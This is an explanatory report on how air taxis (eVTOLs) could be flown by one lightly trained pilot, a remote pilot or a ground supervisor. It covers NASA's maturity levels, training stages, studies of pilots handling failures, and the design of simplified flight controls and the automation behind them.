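# Human oversight of air taxis with one pilot or a remote pilot: limited training, automatic handling of failures, and trust

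## Air taxis, their pilots and supervisors

An air taxi is a small aircraft that carries a few paying passengers on a short trip, usually across a city or between a city and its airport. Most designs now in development are eVTOLs, electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. One typical design, the S4 from the Californian company Joby Aviation, has six electric rotors and room for a pilot and four passengers, according to Gulf News' *Joby, Archer ramp up air taxi certification, production drive*. Urban air mobility (UAM) is the broader term for short passenger and cargo flights in and around a city. NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, has done much of the planning for UAM. In *Description of the NASA Urban Air Mobility Maturity Level (UML) Scale*, Goodrich and Theodore expect typical trips of 10 to 100 miles.

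City air services are older than the electric aircraft. Los Angeles Airways flew helicopters around its region from 1947 to 1971, and New York Airways linked Manhattan with the airports from 1949 to 1979. Mechanical failures helped put both companies out of business, according to *Urban Air Mobility Airspace Integration Concepts and Considerations* by Thipphavong, Apaza and colleagues. Two accidents in 1968 killed dozens of people aboard the Los Angeles helicopters. In 1977, parts of a broken rotor blade fell from the roof of the Pan Am Building in New York and killed a pedestrian.

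Trained crews flew those helicopters. Air taxi developers now want aircraft that one lightly trained person can supervise, on board or from the ground, while software handles failures.

### Three ways to staff a flight

The most familiar arrangement is to have one pilot on board. Thipphavong and colleagues expect the first services to work this way, with air traffic controllers doing what they do today.

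A remote pilot sits on the ground and commands one aircraft through a data link. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that Reliable Robotics has flown an automated Cessna Caravan at Albuquerque, New Mexico, while its remote pilot was in Mountain View, California.

A supervisor also works from the ground, but the aircraft flies itself. The supervisor watches one or more aircraft and steps in with high-level commands, such as to divert to another landing site. Joby came close to this arrangement in 2026, when it sent a self-flying Cessna Grand Caravan across the United States with a ground-based operator monitoring it. Both Cessnas are conventional airplanes that need a runway, and both carried a safety pilot. Joby says its safety pilot touched no controls on the eastbound crossing. That is encouraging, but the flight was allowed largely because the pilot could have intervened at any moment.

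China has already certified a pilotless passenger aircraft made by EHang, according to New Atlas' *FAA greenlights eVTOL aircraft operations across the USA*.

### What the person in charge does

US federal aviation regulations make one person, the pilot in command, directly responsible for each flight and give them the final say over it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot in command may break the operating rules as far as the emergency requires. The role depends on legal authority, not on where the person sits, but Goodrich and Theodore point out that the general operating rules implicitly assume a pilot on board. Companies that want to fly without one therefore have more to settle with the regulator. "Operator" is a looser word for anyone responsible for a flight in progress, whether a veteran captain or a supervisor who has taken a short course.

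Pilots learn to prioritize their work in the order aviate, navigate, communicate. Aviating means keeping the aircraft under control, at a safe speed, height and attitude. Navigating means knowing where the aircraft is and deciding where it should go. Communicating means informing controllers, the company and the passengers. The order reflects how quickly neglecting each task can kill. A pilot who loses control may have seconds left, while a wrong heading usually takes minutes to become dangerous and a late radio call often does no harm. If a rotor stops over water, the pilot first steadies the aircraft, then decides whether to fly on or turn back, and only then makes a radio call.

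Automation has already taken over much of the first task. Goodrich and Theodore expect eVTOLs to be unstable in vertical flight and to have more motors and control surfaces than a person could coordinate by hand, so even a pilot on board needs a computer to turn stick movements into motor commands. Developers now also want to automate the second task, choosing where to go after a failure.

A contingency is an event that makes the planned flight unsafe or impossible and calls for a new plan. An emergency is a contingency with immediate danger. For example, a battery that drains too fast is a contingency that becomes an emergency once no landing site is within reach.

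Control may pass from the automation to a person or back during a flight, which is called a handover. Handing control to the automation is usually easier, because a person who receives control during a failure has to work out what has happened while already flying the aircraft.

### One ordinary flight

On 30 October 2026 Joby's S4 flew from Albert Whitted Airport in St. Petersburg, Florida, to Tampa International in about 20 minutes. A CX300, a runway airplane from the Vermont company Beta Technologies, flew alongside. The two aircraft were retracing the first scheduled airline flight, according to AIN's *Joby and Beta Kick Off Florida eIPP Flights* (2026). Tony Jannus piloted that flight in 1914, carrying one paying passenger in a flying boat, and took 23 minutes.

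Suppose an operating company sold seats on this route. NASA's *Urban Air Mobility (UAM) Vision Concept of Operations (ConOps)* describes who would do what on such a trip at a later stage, when hundreds of aircraft would be flying over one city. The table compares that plan with a simplified version of the same trip, in which a pilot is on board and the work is divided as it is today.

| Phase | One pilot on board, today's division of work | NASA's plan for hundreds of aircraft |
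|---|---|---|
| Before takeoff | The company plans the flight; the pilot checks weather, battery and aircraft | The company files the plan; a private traffic service resolves conflicts with other flights; the regulator approves by automated data exchange; aircraft and crew check the systems |
| Takeoff | A controller clears the flight; the pilot takes off | The company approves departure; the traffic service passes on the authorization and the aircraft's place in the queue; aircraft and crew carry out the takeoff |
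| Climb and cruise | The pilot flies, watches for traffic and talks to controllers | Aircraft exchange data to keep apart; aircraft and crew monitor the systems; the company changes the destination if necessary |
| Descent and landing | A controller clears the landing; the pilot checks that the site is clear and lands | The traffic service clears the landing; the landing site's staff and the aircraft or its crew each confirm that the pad is clear |

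In the NASA plan, the regulator keeps its authority over the airspace but takes no active part after departure. Controllers, who today talk to the pilot throughout the flight, have little involvement in a normal trip.

NASA's original table covers "aircraft and aircraft crew" in a single row, which does not divide the work between the human and the software and allows the crew to be on board or remote. The same document lists that division as an open question, along with what the crew should do when something goes wrong and how the answer changes if nobody is on board. The plan is therefore fairly complete for normal flights but does not define the human's job during a failure.

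### NASA's maturity levels

NASA divides the development of urban air mobility (UAM) into six maturity levels, UML-1 to UML-6. The levels differ in the number of aircraft flying over one metropolitan area, the complexity of the operation (how many landing sites, how close to dense districts, in what visibility) and the reliance on automation, which determines what the human has to do.

| Level | Aircraft aloft over one city | Automation and the human's part |
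|---|---|---|
| UML-1 | No commercial service | Late certification tests and demonstrations |
| UML-2 | Fewer than 100 | Automation assists; humans keep full responsibility for safety |
| UML-3 | Fewer than 100, in more complex operations | Automation also steps in against specific hazards, such as collisions; humans keep full responsibility |
| UML-4 | Hundreds | Automation performs certain functions without a human to check them; each aircraft still has its own pilot, on board or remote |
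| UML-5 | Thousands | Safety no longer requires a dedicated human in real time, even in novel situations |
| UML-6 | Tens of thousands | Nobody needs to monitor continuously |

The step from UML-3 to UML-4 matters most for pilots. Up to UML-3, a person must be ready to handle any failure of the automation. At UML-4, the developer has shown that the automation performs particular functions dependably enough that no person has to back it up. Goodrich and Theodore expect this to reduce training, because pilots could stop learning and practising procedures for obscure failures. They still expect general human oversight at UML-4, with one pilot for each aircraft. At UML-5, one person supervises several aircraft.

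In their 2020 paper *Intelligent Contingency Management for Urban Air Mobility*, Gregory, Campbell and colleagues designed software for this intermediate level. They assumed that a human would oversee the flight, remotely or from the cockpit, but that this person might no longer be a highly trained pilot. In their design, the human is an "operator" and the aircraft increasingly handles faults and failures on its own.

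Goodrich and Theodore treat lighter training as a step that follows once the automation has been shown to work. Gregory and colleagues start by assuming lighter training and ask what the automation must then be able to do. The approaches are compatible as long as the automation is shown to work before training is cut. If a company cuts training first, there may be nobody on the flight who can handle a failure that the software cannot.

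Companies may not follow the scale in order, either. Goodrich and Theodore note that several developers plan to adopt remote piloting quickly for economic reasons, before the other features of UML-4.

### Why companies want fewer or less trained pilots

A pilot on board takes up a seat that could be sold to a passenger. Joby's S4 has five seats, so without a pilot on board it could carry five paying passengers instead of four, an increase of 25% on every full flight.

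The pilot's wage must also be split among the few passengers on a short flight. As an illustration, if a pilot costs the company $120 an hour and the aircraft makes two trips an hour with three passengers each, the pilot adds $20 to the cost of each passenger's trip. A remote pilot on the same pay who commands one aircraft frees the seat but still adds $20. One supervisor on that pay for four such aircraft adds $5. Most of the saving in wages comes from having one supervisor for several aircraft, which also relies most on automation. In its plan, NASA aims for both more flights per human operator and cheaper crew training.

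Finding enough pilots is another problem. An aircraft that rises on engine thrust and cruises on wings is classed as powered lift, and its pilots need a separate rating. When Goodrich and Theodore wrote, very few civilians held one, and there were almost no qualified instructors because there were no civil powered-lift aircraft to learn on. The commercial rating also required cross-country flights longer than most battery aircraft could manage. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has since finished updating its rules so that powered-lift aircraft can operate, according to its *Advanced Air Mobility* page. Pilots still have to be trained, however, and at UML-4 a single city would need hundreds of them on duty at once, plus others to relieve them.

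Patterson, Isaacson and colleagues (2021) report in *An Initial Concept for Intermediate-State, Passenger-Carrying Urban Air Mobility Operations* that two market studies for NASA suggested air taxis would become profitable and affordable to the general public only at about UML-4. Gregory and colleagues hold that the market will reach its full potential only with autonomous aircraft. US companies have no fares from regular eVTOL service to test these forecasts against. If the market studies are right, companies could make money while each aircraft still has its own pilot, and the savings at that stage would have to come from heavier traffic and shorter training.

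### Where things stand in December 2026

No eVTOL air taxi has an FAA type certificate, the regulator's finding that a design meets its safety standards. Routine commercial service in the United States requires this certificate, aircraft built to the certified design, pilots rated to fly them and an approved air carrier.

Joby has completed three of the five stages of certification. At the end of October it said that its own share of the fourth stage was 83% complete and the FAA's 78%, according to Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat*. The company expects to train FAA pilots and run further tests of its own in the first half of 2027. FAA pilots will fly the aircraft in the tests that count towards certification only after that, according to Ryan (2026) in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*. Goodrich and Theodore warn that a certificate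 may still be a year or more away when the FAA authorizes such tests. Joby has not announced a date.

Two rivals hold a market survey certificate, a lesser approval that allows demonstration flights before type certification. Comoglio (2026) reported in October, in *FAA Grants First eVTOL Market Survey Certificate to BETA Technologies*, that Beta's A250 was the first eVTOL to get one. Archer Aviation's Midnight got one in November, for runway flights only. Archer had not yet completed a piloted transition from vertical flight to flight on the wing.

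The FAA runs the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, which lets companies fly real missions with uncertified aircraft. An FAA official told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that the program will supply data for certification. It has eight projects across 28 states. Electric and hybrid-electric aircraft have carried medicines, disaster-response gear and a genetically modified pig heart under the program, but no air taxi passenger has paid a fare. Many of these aircraft are not eVTOLs; the heart travelled in two Beta airplanes that take off from runways.

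NASA defines UML-1 as the level of certification tests and demonstrations. The agency once expected this level to be reached in 2021, according to Vertical, a helicopter trade magazine. Companies have also missed their forecasts, moving the target for a first service from 2023 to 2024, then to 2025 and 2026. Joby and Archer now both aim for 2027.

Joby and Archer will begin with pilots on board, but both are also investing in aircraft that fly themselves. Joby acquired its self-flying Cessna when it bought the company Xwing. Archer has agreed to buy Wisk, a developer of self-flying air taxis, from Boeing, and in November was waiting for the last of nearly 20 approvals, according to Asianet Newsable's *ACHR Stock Tumbles Overnight On Earnings Miss*.

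## What operators with little training can do when something fails

Simplified controls may let a novice fly an ordinary air taxi trip after a short course. Much of what pilots learn in longer training matters only when a flight goes wrong. A company that wants to cut training therefore needs to know what experienced pilots can do in a failure, and which of those abilities its software would have to provide.

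### What each stage of training adds

Pilots in the United States earn licences and ratings in stages. The table gives the minimum flying hours for airplanes, and hours from earlier stages count towards later totals.

| Stage | Minimum flying time | What it adds | Practice with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private licence | 40 hours | Flying by hand, navigation, weather, airspace | Stalls; landing after a simulated engine failure |
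| Instrument rating | 40 hours on instruments | Flying without a view outside | Failed instruments; recovery from unusual attitudes |
| Commercial licence | 250 hours in total | More precise flying; permission to fly for pay | Similar emergencies, to a tighter standard |
| Airline transport licence and airline course | 1,500 hours in total, with reductions for some graduates and military pilots | Working as a crew; one specific type of airliner | Engine failures, fires and other faults in a simulator, repeated about every year |

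Battiste and Strybel estimate in *Development of Urban Air Mobility (UAM) Vehicles for Ease of Operation* that a private licence takes about 60 hours in practice, and that qualifying to carry passengers in marginal weather takes about 350 hours and $18,000 in total. The legal minimum is nearer 250 hours, because the 250 hours required for a commercial licence can include the other hours, which their total counts separately.

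Flight hours are a rough guide to how someone will cope with a failure, because a pilot can fly most of the 250 hours in good weather without one. Failures become the main subject of training only at the airlines, and even there the practice is narrow. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) describes simulator sessions in which instructors present one malfunction after another, often resetting the simulator before the crew has finished with the last one. Nearly every simulated fault has a checklist, and the checklist nearly always works. Crews seldom have to avoid traffic or deal with worsening weather at the same time. Most airlines also treat the number of training days as fixed, so they tend to drop whatever the regulator does not require.

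### Skills, rules and reasoning

In 1983, Jens Rasmussen, an engineer who studied how people run complex plants, divided human performance into three levels. Skill-based performance consists of practised movements that need little conscious attention, such as holding an aircraft level. In rule-based performance, a person recognizes a situation and applies a stored procedure, such as running the engine fire checklist when a fire warning comes on. In knowledge-based performance, no stored procedure fits, so the person has to reason from an understanding of how the aircraft works and test a plan mentally before acting on it. This is slow and takes up a lot of working memory.

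Stress impairs pilots' reasoning much more than their well-learned movements on the controls. Burian and colleagues summarize laboratory and field research in which people under stress fixed their attention on the most threatening cue and could hold less in working memory. Pilots in that state have trouble with calculations such as the landing distance on a wet runway.

Drills help because they let operators recognise a failure and follow a procedure instead of having to reason out what to do. This works for single failures, which are few enough to practise. Suppose an aircraft has 40 distinct failures and each takes 20 minutes to practise. Practising each one once takes about 13 hours. The same failures make 780 pairs, which would take 260 hours at 20 minutes each, even without varying the weather, the height or the state of the landing site. Instructors can choose the most dangerous pairs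 but cannot cover them all, and they cannot drill the procedure for a failure that nobody has foreseen, because none exists.

Incident reports show the same divide. Burian and Barshi reviewed 107 voluntary reports of emergencies and abnormal situations from the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. They classed 22 of the events as "textbook" cases, usually a single malfunction that crews practise often and that has a good checklist. Crews handled 19 of these well, compared with only 6 of the other 85. The gap is large, but these figures are not failure rates for pilots in general. Crews may be more likely to report an event that went badly, and the reviewers also counted cases in which the checklist or somebody outside the cockpit was at fault.

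When no single checklist covers an event, experienced crews can sometimes handle it by combining procedures they know by heart. In April 1988 an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. The crew estimated that they completed all or much of 17 checklists in the 13 minutes before they landed, largely from memory. One of them had time to consult the written checklists only twice. An operator who had just finished a short course would know far fewer procedures to combine.

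The National Academies' *Advancing Aerial Mobility* (2020), an expert committee's review, predicts that pilots with less training will be less prepared for emergencies, since well-trained pilots already struggle with the workload. The inference is reasonable, but it is based on the difficulties of trained pilots, not on tests of pilots with little training.

### Failures that pilots do not expect

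Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well drilled responses carry over to less familiar circumstances. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes their experiment, in which 18 working Boeing 747 pilots faced emergencies in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those in training. When the same emergencies arose in circumstances that differed from the usual drill, pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors. In Rasmussen's terms, they had the right rule but did not always recognize that it applied. Geven attributed this to predictable drills, which never give pilots practice in recognizing an emergency in its various forms.

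Surprise alone can make it harder for pilots to follow a familiar procedure. In another simulator experiment, 20 pilots each recovered from an aerodynamic stall, in which the wing loses lift, once expecting it and once not. They had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them.

Startle is a reflex response to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens, and it lasts until the person has made sense of the new situation. In a narrative review of pilot stress and startle, Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023) report that startle disrupts simple movements for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10, and can impair information processing for 30 to 60 seconds. US incident reports from 1994 to 2013 include 902 that mention surprise and 134 that mention startle, so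 surprise seems to be the more common problem.

A pilot must also notice the event before any procedure can help. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) pooled 26 studies, nearly all in simulators, of unexpected but clearly visible events, such as a warning light coming on or an aircraft appearing on the runway. Pilots missed 32% of these events. The miss rate was 48% for the first such event a pilot met in a study and 29% for later ones. Pilots only had to detect the events, not diagnose them, so the figures do not include any later mistakes.

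Some displays that made normal flying easier also made unexpected events harder to notice. A highway-in-the-sky display, which draws the planned route as a path through the air, could suit an operator with little training. But pilots missed 45% of unexpected events outside the window with this display and 22% without it. Hooey and colleagues suggest that the display holds the pilot's attention and leaves less time to look outside. Many of their studies used private pilots flying alone, who resemble air taxi operators more than airline crews do. However, a simulator may exaggerate or understate the problem, and a second pilot might catch some of what the first one misses.

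Better training can reduce these difficulties without necessarily taking longer. In one experiment, pilots who practised in unpredictable and varied scenarios coped better with an unexpected situation than pilots who practised in a predictable order, and did no worse on the control tests. A short course built around varied failures may therefore prepare an operator better than one would expect from its length.

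### A failed rotor above a closed landing site

The time an operator has to think depends on the air taxi's battery. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

An eVTOL with six rotors is hovering 100 metres up, about to descend to a rooftop pad. One rotor stops just as staff close the pad because the previous aircraft has broken down on it. The battery can still supply 20 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Hovering on the remaining rotors takes 720 kilowatts, or 0.2 kWh per second, while flying on the wing takes 180 kilowatts, or 0.05 kWh per second. The nearest open site is 2 kilometres away, or 40 seconds at cruising speed.

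The flight-control software keeps the aircraft level throughout. The operator has to do the rest.

| Step | What it involves | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Noticing both the rotor warning and the message about the pad | 5 s | 1 kWh |
| Diagnosis | Confirming that the rotor has stopped; working out that the aircraft can still hover, but at higher power | 10 s | 2 kWh |
| Choice of site | Rejecting the option of waiting; comparing other sites with the energy left | 10 s | 2 kWh |
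| Acceleration | Leaving the hover and getting up to speed on the wing | 20 s | 4 kWh |
| Diversion | Flying 2 km on the wing | 40 s | 2 kWh |
| Landing | Slowing down and descending vertically | 45 s | 9 kWh |
| Total | | 130 s | 20 kWh |

The operator can spend at most 25 seconds on the first three steps, because taking that long leaves the battery empty at landing. Each extra second of hovering uses as much energy as flying 200 metres on the wing. If the nearest open site were 6 kilometres away, the operator would have 5 seconds. After 55 seconds of hovering, the aircraft has only enough energy to land on whatever is below it.

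Either problem would be manageable alone. The drill for a failed rotor would probably be to land as soon as possible, and the usual response to a blocked pad is to wait or go around. Here the operator cannot land on the pad, and waiting uses energy faster than before. Somebody has to see that the two procedures conflict and work out a third response, probably while still startled. The impairment that Diarra and colleagues describe can last longer than the 25 seconds.

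Measured reaction times suggest that even professionals would have little time to spare. When airspeed readings became unreliable in an Airbus A320 simulator, test pilots took an average of 23 seconds to react and airline pilots took 43. An air taxi operator would face a different fault in a different aircraft, and might react faster to a plain warning on the display. Still, the operator in the example only just reaches the open site after a 23-second delay, and after 43 seconds the aircraft has to come down almost where it is.

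An experienced pilot might gain time by leaving the hover first and diagnosing the fault afterwards. If the aircraft starts accelerating after 5 seconds and then circles using lift from its wing, the operator has about 80 seconds to think instead of 20. This only works if the failed rotor does not make accelerating dangerous, but a short course could teach this simple rule. The operating company could also have the aircraft carry a larger energy reserve, which would reduce its range or passenger capacity, or have software choose the landing site.

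### How automation affects practised skills

A short course teaches an operator few skills, and automation then leaves little chance to practise them. An experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center measured which skills last in pilots who started with far more of them. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with different amounts of automation.

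The pilots' hand flying was rusty but mostly sound, although only two of them ever practised with all the automatic aids off. Keeping track of the flight was harder. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them, only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach.

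The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified the fault. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not resolve it. With a faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, even though other altimeters in the cockpit were working. When a blockage falsified all the airspeed readings, 15 of the 16 followed them until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set off that warning four times or more, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots who said they practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better.

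Pilots whose minds wandered more during the sessions also set off more stall warnings. This does not establish that inattention caused the errors, because the study had only 16 pilots and measured thoughts and performance at different times. But it fits the researchers' view that pilots retain their thinking skills if they keep following what the automation is doing.

The results are more worrying for a lightly trained operator than for the 747 pilots, who kept their hand-flying skills because they had once learned them thoroughly. The researchers warned that this finding might not hold if future training put less weight on such skills. Automation can do the hand flying in an eVTOL, but the operator still has to follow the aircraft's progress and recognize when something is wrong. These were the skills that had faded most in pilots with thousands of hours of experience.

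### One pilot instead of two

Nearly all the airline evidence comes from aircraft with two pilots. In a failure, one can fly while the other reads the checklist, talks to controllers and catches mistakes. Even two pilots can be overloaded. One crew reported to the Aviation Safety Reporting System that they had struggled to read their checklist during a cabin pressure problem at night, while wearing oxygen masks and trying to talk to controllers. They wrote that turning on the cockpit lights sooner would have helped.

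NASA has compared airliners flown by a normal crew, a reduced crew and a single pilot. On normal flights, pilots rated their workload almost as high with two pilots as with one, although a questionnaire after the tests showed a significant effect of crew size. In abnormal situations, a single pilot's workload can reach critical levels. Even so, a report on reduced crews quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation credits the "adaptability of human pilots" with safe recoveries, including some by a single pilot. Those flying alone were trained airline pilots, so their recoveries are little guide to what a novice would do with the same workload.

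*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (2025), written for EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, notes that single-pilot flight is common in general aviation and the military but novel in commercial air transport. Flying an air taxi is also less demanding than flying an airliner because the aircraft has fewer systems, trips are short and software handles the stabilization. But a short trip may leave the only pilot no quiet period in which to catch up, because the aircraft is close to landing and has a small battery. No one else can take over if the pilot falls ill.

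### Whether pilots cause more accidents than they prevent

Advocates of automation can reply that pilots are the main cause of accidents, so an aircraft with less human involvement should be safer. Analyses of accident data implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, according to *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019). For helicopters, Battiste and Strybel cite a safety team that attributed 68% of accidents in 2006 to poor pilot judgement.

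Some of these accidents are strong evidence for automation. Sallee and Gibbons (1998) studied accidents and incidents in which pilots responded inappropriately to a single benign engine malfunction. The malfunction alone need not have brought the aircraft down, and software that carried out the right procedure every time might have saved it. Single faults like these are also the easiest to write procedures for.

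But the 80% figure counts only failures. Holbrook argues that designers who ignore what people contribute to safety run a significant and largely unrecognized risk. When a pilot notices a wrong reading, works around it and lands on time, there is usually no accident report. Airlines have had about 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights in recent years, according to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*. If human error played a part in 80% of them, that is about 0.11 per million flights. If, for illustration, pilots saved one flight in a million from an otherwise fatal fault, they would prevent about nine times as many fatal accidents as human error contributes to.

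The label "human error" can also hide a fault in the automation or in how people learned to use it. In 1991 the engines of an MD-81 airliner took in ice on takeoff from Sweden, which damaged them and made them surge. An automatic system increased the power without the pilots' knowledge, which made the surging worse and contributed to the failure of both engines. Burian and colleagues report that neither the pilots nor the airline knew the aircraft had this system. Automation that removes one opportunity for error can create another for whoever has to deal with its unexpected behaviour.

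Comparing accident rates between different kinds of flying does not establish how much training matters either. Fatal airline accidents have fallen from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 now. The trainee study credits training with much of this, but engines, navigation, weather forecasts and collision warnings improved over the same period. US general aviation, which includes private flying, has had roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours in recent years. If an average airline flight lasts two hours, the general aviation rate per hour is more than a hundred times the airline rate.

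The safety gap between private and airline pilots is not clear evidence for long training. Most private pilots have far less training, but they also tend to fly alone, in simpler aircraft that often have one engine, and without an airline's maintenance and flight planning. Helicopter accidents help a little to separate training from these other factors, because many helicopter pilots are professionals. But helicopters fly low, near wires and buildings, and often land at sites with no tower or runway. Battiste and Strybel cite an analysis of 5,051 helicopter accidents from 1982 to 2008 in which loss of control, flying into terrain, weather and failure to keep clear of objects were among the leading hazards. Air taxis will also fly low and land in confined sites, but their software should make loss of control less likely. Data on these groups therefore can't show how a lightly trained operator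 would perform in a highly automated eVTOL. A fair comparison would put operators with different amounts of training in the same aircraft, on the same routes and with the same failures.

If companies do cut training, the software will have to make the unnoticed corrections that pilots make today. As a first step, Gregory and colleagues identified strategies that crews use in routine flights, turned them into rules for a software agent, and checked mathematically that a model of the agent met seven requirements. The method can capture only strategies that researchers have identified, and Holbrook complains that the industry has collected little information about what pilots do right.

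The National Academies expect established emergency procedures to give automation a good starting point. When no procedure fits, they say, neither a pilot nor software can guarantee a correct response, but trying to adapt offers a better chance of survival than shutting down. Experienced pilots have sometimes managed to adapt. An operator with little training would probably manage it less often, so the software would have to compensate in situations its designers had not foreseen.

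## Simplified flight controls and the training they replace

Simplified vehicle operations is the industry's name for designing controls, displays and automation so that flying needs less skill and training. The savings could be large, since the usual commercial pilot course takes about two years and costs $80,000 to $150,000, according to a McKinsey partner quoted in *Stick and rudder not required* (Head, 2020).

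Easier controls do not shorten that course by themselves. Head points out that regulators have generally certified automation on the assumption that the pilot can fly manually if it fails. The pilot therefore still needs all the old skills, plus enough knowledge of the automation to recognize what has gone wrong. Whether a developer can cut a lesson depends on which task the software takes over and what happens when it fails.

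### Five layers of control

The lowest layer is stabilization. Sensors measure how the aircraft is rotating, and a computer adjusts motors and control surfaces to cancel any movement that nobody commanded. Battiste and Strybel trace its development in military jets, where the first systems had no more than 10% of the control authority and their corrections sometimes conflicted with the pilot's. Later ones had 50%. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick only sends signals to a computer, which has full authority over the controls. Stabilization removes the need for the constant small corrections that make hovering a helicopter so hard to learn.

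The next layer maps a stick movement to a speed or direction. In a conventional helicopter, tilting to the right makes the aircraft accelerate to the right, and levelling it again leaves it drifting. To stop over a spot, the pilot has to tilt left and then level the aircraft just as the drift stops. With a simplified control, pushing the stick halfway to the right might command 5 knots to the right, and letting go commands zero. The computer works out the tilt, so the operator no longer has to learn which attitude and power setting will produce a given path.

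An eVTOL with a wing also has to change from hovering on its rotors to cruising on its wing. Milz, May and colleagues (2026) note in *Taming the Tilt* that pilots of early aircraft of this kind coordinated control surfaces, engine power and tilt angle by hand, which contributed to more accidents. Harrier jet pilots had a "three-hand problem" because they had to work a stick, a thrust lever and a nozzle lever at the same time during takeoff and landing. With an automatic transition, the operator asks for more speed and the computer coordinates the controls.

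The same stick movement may still need different effects in hover and in cruise. Chakraborty, in *Piloted Simulation Based Assessment of Simplified Vehicle Operations for Urban Air Mobility*, a NASA webcast, describes a way to blend them for sideways movements of the stick:

bank angle = ζ × (bank angle for hover) + (1 − ζ) × (bank angle for cruise)

The hover rule's weight, ζ, is 1 below 40 knots and 0 above 50 knots, and decreases linearly in between. At 45 knots it is 0.5, so if the hover rule gave 4 degrees of bank and the cruise rule gave 20, the aircraft would bank 12 degrees. The operator feels no sudden change and has no mode to select.

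Envelope protection keeps the aircraft within safe limits of speed, bank and load, whatever the operator does with the stick. It replaces the skills of recognizing an approaching stall and recovering from unusual attitudes. Carl Dietrich, who chaired the committee on simplified operations at the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), told Head that pilots fail to keep control about once in 100,000 flight hours. That figure is rough, since it is close to the rate of fatal accidents from all causes in US general aviation. However, loss of control is a leading cause of those accidents.

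Boeing lets the pilot override these limits, while Airbus does not. An operator who has never learned to recover from a stall would have little use for an override. But without one, safety depends on the sensors and software being right, and in the two 737 MAX crashes, software acting on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The last layer manages onboard systems, such as battery cooling and the distribution of power among the motors. Pilots no longer need to memorize much of the technical knowledge about these systems or use checklists to adjust each one by hand.

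### When a skill can leave the syllabus

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simplified Vehicle Operations* uses electronic engine control to explain when training becomes unnecessary. Air gets thinner with height, so in many older airplanes the pilot adjusts a lever during flight to keep the right mixture of fuel and air in the piston engine. A full authority digital engine control (FADEC) sets the mixture at all times and has no backup mode in which the pilot takes over, so the pilot does not need to learn how to adjust it.

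An ordinary autopilot fails this test. It may switch itself off when it detects a fault, so a pilot who uses it for 99% of every flight must still be fully trained to fly by hand. Dietrich told Head that manufacturers have usually chosen this design because it is cheaper. The pilot had to be qualified anyway, so there was little reason to pay for more backup.

In practice, "never reverts to the pilot" means that the function must fail extremely rarely. Dietrich mentions systems that fail once in a billion flight hours. Suppose a fleet flies 2 million hours a year and each operator flies 1,000. If a function failed once in 100,000 hours, the fleet would have 20 failures a year, but an individual operator would face one about once in 100 years. The company could not predict which operators would need the skill to handle it, so it would have to train all of them and keep them in practice. If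 the function failed once in a billion hours, the fleet would have one failure every 500 years.

According to Head, GAMA proposes a lower standard, which requires the automation to be more reliable than a comparable pilot doing the same job. That may not be enough to justify dropping the training, because the fair comparison is with automation backed up by a trained pilot. Suppose a pilot flying by hand loses control once in 100,000 hours, and the automation fails half as often, once in 200,000. If trained pilots could recover from nine out of ten of those failures, the two together would lose control only once in 2 million hours. Without the pilot's training, the aircraft would lose control ten times as often.

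Nobody could fly most eVTOLs, some of which have as many as 18 motors, without the flight computer, so teaching pilots to do so would be pointless. The manufacturer must separately demonstrate that the computer is reliable.

When a function fails, the aircraft can also fall back on simpler automation. Head describes an example from Anna Dietrich, co-founder of the Community Air Mobility Initiative, and the aviation lawyer Erin Rivera. In their example, a camera system that checks unprepared landing areas stops working, and the aircraft uses a backup system to fly to a known helipad or runway. The operator then doesn't need training to land by eye in an unprepared area, which is difficult, if the aircraft has enough energy to reach the helipad or runway.

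Even when a function meets the test, pilots may still need related training. A pilot with a FADEC never adjusts the mixture but still has to know what to do if the engine stops. An eVTOL computer may redistribute power on its own after a motor failure, but someone still has to decide whether to continue the trip.

### Simulator flights by people who are not pilots

With FAA funding, Chakraborty's team at Auburn University tested two control layouts on 21 people. Five were flight instructors, nine had a pilot's licence or were training for one, and seven had only a driving licence. None of those with flying experience had flown helicopters. Chakraborty, Comer and colleagues (2024), some of them FAA staff, published the study in a journal under almost the same title as the webcast.

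The participants watched instructional videos before their visit and heard a recorded explanation before each task. They then flew a simulated eVTOL with separate rotors for lift and cruise. The two control layouts resembled those of an airplane and a helicopter. Milz and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) put all the controls on a single stick, as Battiste and Strybel had done in an earlier design.

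| What the operator wants | Auburn, airplane style | Auburn, helicopter style | Battiste and Strybel | Milz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb or descend | Right stick forward or back | Left stick up or down | Buttons on the stick, in hover | Separate height control |
| Speed up or slow down | Left stick forward or back | Right stick forward or back | Stick forward or back | Stick forward or back |
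| Turn on the spot | Twist the right stick | Left stick left or right | Buttons on the stick | Twist the stick |

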